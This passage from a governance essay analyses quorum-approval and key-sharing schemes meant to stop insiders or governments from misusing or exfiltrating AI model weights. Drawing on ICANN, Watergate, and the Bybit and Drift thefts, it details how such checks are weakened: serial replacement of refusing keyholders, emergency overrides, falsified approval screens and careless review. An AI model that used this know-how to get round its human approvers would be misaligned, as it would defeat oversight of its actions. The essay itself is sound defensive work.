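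Simmons also describes multilevel schemes, in which a keyholder's power depends on rank. Two vice-presidents or three senior tellers might open a bank vault, and a vice-president can stand in for a missing teller. Shamir's version does something similar by giving senior people more pieces of the key. Simmons objected that the most senior might end up with more secret material than they could keep safe, and he found a way to give everyone a piece of the same size, whose value depends on how it relates to the other pieces. This makes the secret material easier to protect, but a senior usurper still needs fewer recruits than a junior one.

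A third design, which Simmons calls a prepositioned scheme, would help more. People receive their pieces in advance, but even if every holder colludes, the pieces are useless until somebody sends a further piece of information. Missile crews were in a similar position once the enable code was no longer kept in their capsules. If an outside body held the activating information for an AI company, the company's own keyholders could not use their pieces until that body sent it.

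The most concrete proposal for mixing insiders and outsiders came from Valdis Kletnieks, in the 2010 mailing-list exchange about ICANN's root key. He thought the only real requirement was that ICANN be unable to sign anything without the outsiders. He suggested making 12 shares, giving six to ICANN and one each to six outsiders, and requiring 11 to sign. ICANN would need at least five of the outsiders, and all six outsiders together would still need at least five of ICANN's shares.

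This is a plain 11-of-12 rule with unequal holdings, and it works like a compartmented scheme. To see its downside, suppose a usurper already controls all six of ICANN's shares. Suppose also that the outsiders come from different organizations, and that each has a 90% chance of being available and, as above, a 5.95% chance of wrongly approving.

| Outside approvals required | Enough outsiders approve wrongly | Enough are available | Refusals that block |
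|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.37% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.017% | 98.4% | 3 |
| 5 of 6 (Kletnieks) | 4 in a million | 88.6% | 2 |

Kletnieks's numbers are the most secure, but absences would stop about one signing in nine, and any two outsiders could deliberately block one. Requiring four of the six looks better for signings that must happen on schedule. Requiring five might suit the export of model weights, which can usually wait. All of these figures depend on ICANN being unable to obtain the shares without their holders. ICANN's actual officers leave their smartcards in boxes that its staff can drill open, so the outsiders would have to keep their shares somewhere else.

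### How outsiders can fail

An outsider may not understand the request. If well-meaning outsiders believe a false explanation, the usurper could get their approval without recruiting any of them. Google's engineers recommend asking people to approve narrow, well-defined operations, because they can then be much more confident about what they are authorizing. An outsider can sensibly judge a request to copy one named model to one named data centre, but not a request for administrator access until morning. The outsiders could also hire a technical adviser, but if they all rely on the same one, the usurper only has to deceive or recruit that person.

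A company may also reasonably fear that an outside keyholder will tell a newspaper or a competitor about an unreleased model. But that risk deters a usurper too, so a company that demands complete silence from its outside keyholders loses much of their value. It could instead show them the action, the destination and the reason, but not the research behind the model, and name an authority they may always report concerns to. In the exchange about the root key, one participant wanted ICANN to take back the share of a keyholder who had used the role for publicity. Kletnieks answered that the keyholders' names had to be public so that everyone could check who held the shares.

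Delay was another worry in that discussion. One participant wondered whether enough keyholders could reach the same place after a complete failure of the internet, since the failure would disrupt plane reservations. Remote approval avoids the flights but depends on a working network. This is a reason for an AI company to leave emergency shutdowns to its own staff and to seek outsiders' approval only for actions that can wait a day or two.

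Financial dependence is the hardest of these problems to see from outside. A consultant who earns half her income from the company has something very like a boss there, even though the organization chart doesn't show one. A fixed fee for a fixed term would help, particularly if a body outside the chief executive's control chooses and pays her.

The Axie DAO failed in another way, by letting the company it was supposed to check sign on its behalf. It did this to help at a busy time, and outside keyholders who face frequent requests will be tempted to do the same. A rule that no keyholder may approve on another's behalf would have prevented this, and fewer requests would make the rule easier to follow.

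### Who could hold the outside keys for an AI company

The best choice of keyholder depends on who the usurper is. The table rates five kinds of keyholder by how likely each is to refuse a chief executive, or a leader of the company's home government, who wants to misuse a model. The ratings are judgements because there is no record of such a quorum to measure.

| Keyholder | Against the chief executive | Against the home government | Main drawback |
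|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Moderate | Weak | Shares the company's owners and interests |
| Auditor | Moderate | Weak | Usually depends on the company's fees |
| Employee of a rival firm | Strong | Weak | May block legitimate work and learn secrets |
| Government official | Strong | None | Has the usurper as a boss |
| Foreign keyholder | Strong | Strong | Slow, and the home government may object |

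Board members know the company, can legally see its secrets and can often remove the chief executive. But the chief executive may sit on the board and may have helped choose its other members. For a quota, it seems safest to count board members as part of the company unless someone independent appoints them.

Auditors are used to handling confidential material and have a professional reputation to lose. But most check records after the event and may know little about AI. An evaluator who already works inside the company would understand the requests better, but would also come to share more of its habits.

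A rival firm has the strongest motive to refuse, because a usurper's success would probably ruin it. Its engineers would also understand what they were approving. But the firm would have a motive to refuse legitimate requests too, which suggests giving rivals some of the votes but never a veto. Rivals are less independent than they look if they share an investor or a cloud provider, or if their leaders would rather join a plot than lose to it.

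Government officials don't depend on the company for money, and they can call the police. But five officials from one government share a boss, so the company should count them as one organization, even when they come from different agencies.

Keyholders are outside the home government's reach only if they are foreign, live abroad, and keep their keys there. Foreign keyholders also bring their own governments' interests, so they should come from several countries.

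Suppose a company requires a quorum of its own staff plus three of five outsiders, each of a different kind, including a board member and a foreign keyholder. A chief executive who controls the staff and the board member still needs two of the other four outsiders. A head of government who could compel everyone in the country would have four of the five outside approvals, one more than the rule requires, so the foreign keyholder's refusal would make no difference. To stop the head of government, the rule would have to put foreign keyholders in a separate compartment and require approval from, say, two out of three of them in addition to the other required approvals.

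That would let two foreigners block what the company does with its most valuable technology. A government that sees advanced AI as a national security matter is unlikely to accept this, and could forbid the company to agree to it. Outside keyholders can therefore be a substantial check on a company's own leaders, but they can restrain its government only if that government permits the arrangement.

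## How replacement, emergencies and deception lower the count in use

An approval rule that is sound when a company adopts it can be much weaker two years later, even if nobody changes the numbers in it. Keyholders leave and somebody picks their successors, staff come to rely on the emergency override, and the people who approve requests stop reading them closely.

### Replacing keyholders until enough agree

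A usurper who appoints the keyholders can replace those who refuse until enough agree. President Nixon did something similar on 20 October 1973, in the Saturday Night Massacre mentioned at the start. Nixon wanted Archibald Cox dismissed because Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, was insisting that the White House obey a court order. Only the attorney general could dismiss Cox, and a Justice Department regulation allowed it only for "extraordinary improprieties".

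After the attorney general and his deputy both refused to dismiss Cox, the next official in line, Robert Bork, became acting attorney general and dismissed him the same day, according to *Nader v. Bork* (1973), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Nixon needed only one official to agree, so the two refusals delayed the dismissal by less than a day.

Three days later Bork revoked the regulation that protected Cox, and less than three weeks after that he reinstated it almost unchanged. The judge called this "simply a ruse" and ruled in November that the dismissal had been illegal. But Cox didn't get his job back. He hadn't asked for it, and his successor, Leon Jaworski, was already at work.

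The refusals still achieved a great deal. *Learning the Right Lesson from Watergate* (2013) describes how the public "firestorm" forced Nixon to accept Jaworski, whose persistence led to the release of the tape that ended Nixon's presidency. The outcry worked because a new prosecutor could resume Cox's investigation. If Bork had instead approved copying a model's weights out of a company, the outcry would have come too late.

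A superior can also keep asking until someone agrees, and threatening a whole group can make agreeing seem like a way to protect colleagues. In February 2025, seven US prosecutors resigned rather than ask a court to drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York. Their superior then reportedly told the remaining lawyers in one section to choose somebody to sign the request or lose their jobs, and one volunteered, partly to protect the others.

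Suppose each new keyholder agrees with probability *a*, and the usurper replaces everyone who refuses. To get *m* approvals, he will have to try *m*/*a* people on average. For three approvals, that is 60 people if one in 20 agrees, but only nine if one in three does. He would have to remove 57 people in the first case, which would be hard to miss, but only six in the second, which over two years might pass for ordinary turnover. Auditors should therefore check whether keyholders tend to leave soon after refusing an approval.

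Dismissing approvers helps a usurper only if he can also fill their seats, because a vacant seat can't provide an approval. Fixed terms make dismissal harder if someone enforces them. Members of the US Federal Trade Commission serve seven-year terms, and a statute allowed the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed two of them in March 2025 anyway. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court later held, six to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional.

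That ruling concerns officials who exercise the president's executive power, so it shouldn't affect a private company's contract with its keyholders. But it is a reason not to rely on a fixed term alone when giving an American official a key. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that governors of the Federal Reserve kept their protection, and that Congress could still require a quorum before an agency acts. Under such a rule, a president who dismissed too many members would be left with an agency that couldn't act if the Senate refused to confirm replacements.

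Fixed terms also give little protection against a usurper who is willing to wait. If seven keyholders serve seven-year terms and one term ends each year, a chief executive who holds a key and fills every vacancy with a loyalist will within two years have the two extra approvals he needs.

A delay before a new keyholder's approval counts gives other people time to object. The total delay doesn't grow with the number of refusals, because a usurper can replace several people at once and sound out their successors beforehand. A 30-day delay holds him up for 30 days however many people he replaces, which is still far longer than Nixon had to wait for Bork.

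The most direct remedy is to require other people's consent for changes to the list. The new regulation issued after Cox's dismissal protected Jaworski in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Nixon* (1974) explains that nobody could remove him without the "consensus" of eight congressional leaders. The court also noted that the attorney general could in theory amend or revoke the regulation. A consent rule therefore also has to require consent for changes to the rule itself.

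In a company, the other keyholders could give that consent, but requiring too few of them would make collusion easier. If an action needs three approvals but any two keyholders can fill a vacant seat, a usurper with a key needs only one recruit instead of two, because the pair can admit an ally who gives the third approval. Changing the list of keyholders should therefore require at least as many existing keyholders as the action itself. Keyholders who choose their own successors may also choose people much like themselves, which is a reason to have an outside body nominate the candidates.

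Temporary appointments can get around a rule that requires another body's consent. In 2025, Trump forced out the interim US attorney for eastern Virginia, who had resisted bringing cases against two of Trump's critics, according to sources who spoke to ABC News (2026). His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide, obtained both indictments. The law lets the attorney general fill such a post for 120 days. A judge ruled that the power to make interim appointments then passes to the district court. Otherwise, she reasoned, an administration could avoid Senate confirmation indefinitely by naming a new interim US attorney every 120 days, according to the ABA Journal. She dismissed both cases, and the government appealed.

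A company could copy the 120-day rule by letting the chief executive name a temporary keyholder once, for a short period, after which someone other than the chief executive chooses who fills the seat. A court can throw out an indictment obtained by an improperly appointed official, but some AI actions are irreversible, and a temporary keyholder's approval shouldn't count for those.

### Emergency overrides

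Organizations need overrides because people fall ill and deadlines pass. ICANN's staff can drill open the officers' deposit boxes for this reason. But every override is another way to authorize the action, and the executive in the earlier AI company example needed to recruit only one person to use the override.

Under NIST's guidance on dual authorization, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, organizations should consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* has a different wording, which drops the two-person requirement in such cases. An exception makes sense for shutting down a dangerous system, but it is hard to think of many emergencies in which the public would be safer if one person could copy model weights out of a company within the hour.

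The design of the override determines how much it weakens the rule.

| Kind of override | If the company can undo the action | If nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed afterwards | The usurper benefits until the review | Only fear of punishment deters him |
| Disclosed at once | Colleagues can reverse it within hours | Only fear of punishment deters him |
| Limited in scope | The limit caps the damage | Works if the limit excludes the action |
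| Delayed, with a right to cancel | Colleagues can stop it before it starts | Works if someone reads the notice in time |

Of these safeguards, only a delay that allows cancellation and an exclusion from the override stop the usurper when the action is irreversible. Suppose the override in the example takes effect after a day and any keyholder can cancel it. The executive would need one officer to sign and the other six keyholders not to cancel, so this route would take seven recruits instead of one. The company's effective count would rise only to two, because ordinary approval still takes two. Excluding the action from the override would also raise the count to two.

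Delaying an override may not give keyholders a chance to stop it, because staff use the override when keyholders are out of reach, and a keyholder who can't approve a request probably can't cancel one either. People outside the group, such as an external evaluator or a board member, should therefore also be able to cancel, and the delay should start only once one of them has confirmed receiving the notice.

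A real emergency may not allow a day's wait, but the company can often do the reversible part at once and leave the rest for later. If a fire threatens a data centre, staff could move an encrypted copy of the weights to another site while the keyholders keep control of the decryption key. The copy survives the fire, and nobody can run it until enough keyholders agree.

Review afterwards is still a useful deterrent, provided the usurper can't alter the records. Under NIST's guidance on separating duties, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit. Another NIST control, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. These measures raise the secret number but not the open number.

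Frequent overrides are a warning sign. If each of seven keyholders is available 90% of the time, and their absences are independent, fewer than three are available about one time in 5,700. A company with 200 requests a month should then need an override for this reason about once in 28 months. Holidays and network failures keep several people away at once, so overrides will be needed more often than that. But if staff use the override every month, it has probably become the ordinary route, and the auditor should count it as one.

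### Keyholders who don't know what they are approving

On 21 February 2025, at least three people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what appeared to be a routine transfer out of the cold wallet where the exchange stored reserves. The request they signed actually gave control of the wallet to the Lazarus Group, which had also robbed the Ronin bridge. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, put the loss at more than $1.4 billion and call the hack the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

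Bybit nominally required three signers, but the thieves recruited none of them. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said he was the last to sign, so having a senior signer didn't prevent the theft. Better security on Bybit's own systems might not have prevented it either. DL News reports that investigators traced the attack to Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit's infrastructure.

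Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same compromised interface. Rivas and his co-authors think the interface showed them the transfer they expected. The signers' separate devices would have received the altered request, but in a form that people can't easily read, and the two versions of the request looked much alike. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January, so even a signer who noticed the difference might have let it pass.

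A similar deception worked a year later on Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Its five-member Security Council could act with two members' approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, attackers tricked two members into pre-signing transactions that would transfer control of the platform. On 1 April 2026 the attackers used these approvals and took about $285 million. Approvals on that blockchain normally expire after about 90 seconds, but BlockSec (2026) explains that these stayed valid indefinitely.

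Drift changed its council on 27 March, after the attackers had begun preparing. Blockaid, a company that sells protection against such attacks, says that four of the five members were new and that approved actions took effect with no delay. By 30 March the attackers had tricked a member of the new council too, so replacing most of the keyholders delayed them by a few days at most.

A usurper inside an AI company could trick keyholders into approving an action by having the approval screen display a false request. He would need to recruit only the person who maintains the screen, or nobody if he maintains it himself. The deceived keyholders are likely to raise the alarm once they learn the truth, so deception lowers the number of conspirators needed to act openly more than the number needed to act in secret.

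The remedy is a second display that the people who run the first one don't control. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to falsify any given display. Three keyholders who share one display are all deceived 1% of the time, while three with separate displays are all deceived one time in a million, if the failures are independent. Under a 3-of-7 rule, at least five keyholders need an independent display, because with only four, the attacker could send the request to the three who lack one.

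The display also has to be readable. Rivas and his co-authors argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed, and that a simpler one, limited to ordinary transfers, could have shown each request in plain terms. They also suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. An AI company could build an approval system that can only do things like copy a named model to a named data centre, and have a second system reject any other destination. Approvals should expire within hours so that nobody can collect them for later use.

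### When approval becomes routine

Rivas and his co-authors conclude that Bybit's signers approved the request without carefully checking it, and that designers should expect this. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* describes the transfer as a relatively harmless operation, which probably helps explain the lack of care. Anthropic's staff also reviewed Claude's commands poorly, and almost all of those commands were harmless. Approvals that arrive within seconds and keyholders who never ask questions are signs of careless review.

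A company could require each keyholder to write down, in their own words, what the action will do and why it is needed. This would slow people down, and it might later help to distinguish a keyholder who was fooled from one who colluded. It wouldn't have prevented the Bybit theft by itself, because every signer would have sincerely written that they were moving funds between wallets. The requirement becomes much more useful if an independent system works out the real effect of the request and somebody compares it with what the keyholders wrote.

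The planted test requests suggested earlier measure keyholders' attention only roughly. If seven keyholders each get one test a quarter and together catch all 28 in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Some tests should show a harmless request on the ordinary screen and the true one on the independent display, because a test that is obviously wrong on both wouldn't detect the failure at Bybit.

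Tests also allow a usurper caught by a keyholder to claim that a real attempt was only a test. The company should give an outsider a sealed list of planned tests beforehand, and make sure that approving a test request has no real effect.

### Whether to rotate the duty

NIST suggests rotating dual-authorization duties among people to reduce the risk of collusion. If a usurper has spent a year befriending two keyholders, that effort is wasted when they rotate out. Keyholders who serve together briefly also have less time to talk each other into wrongdoing.

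The argument against rotation is that it increases the number of people who have held access. Suppose a 3-of-7 rule applies and, as assumed earlier, each person has a 5% chance of being corruptible. If the same seven people serve for five years, the chance that at least three are corruptible is 0.38%. If the company replaces all seven every year, 35 people serve, and the chance that at least one year's group contains three or more corruptible members is 1.9%. If former keyholders also keep working credentials, the usurper can recruit any three of the 35, and the chance that at least three are corruptible is about 25%.

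Which argument is stronger depends on why people collude. If some people would always agree and others never would, rotation gives the usurper more chances to find someone willing. If most people become willing only after long cultivation, rotation interrupts it. RAND's cases of colleagues who drifted into theft together fit the second explanation better, but those cases are few and weren't about seizing power.

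Rotation also makes the other problems worse. Every rotation requires new appointments, so a chief executive who chooses the new keyholders could replace the whole group in a year without dismissing anybody. New keyholders are also less likely to know what a normal request looks like.

For most companies, keeping a stable group and drawing the approvers for each request from it at random seems better than rotating members. The usurper then can't predict whom to befriend, and the number of people with access stays the same. If a company does rotate members, it should replace one or two at a time and cancel their credentials on the day they leave.

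### A yearly recount

An auditor who recounts the threshold each year could work through this list:

1. Write down who fills each role by name, including the people who maintain the approval screen, and mark anyone who holds two roles.
2. Check that the credentials of everyone who has left no longer work.
3. For each new keyholder, record who chose them, whom they replaced, and whether that person had recently refused a request.
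4. Count the recruits needed for every route, overrides included, and report the open and secret numbers along with the route that sets each one.
5. Confirm that changing the list or the rule takes at least as many people as the action itself.
6. Compare the number of overrides with the number that absences would explain, and check who received notice of each one and when.
7. Sit beside several keyholders as they approve real requests, and compare what they see with what the system then does.
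8. Look at how long approvals take, how often keyholders refuse, how many planted tests they catch, and whether any old approvals are still valid.
9. Give the result to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, and record who appointed the auditor.
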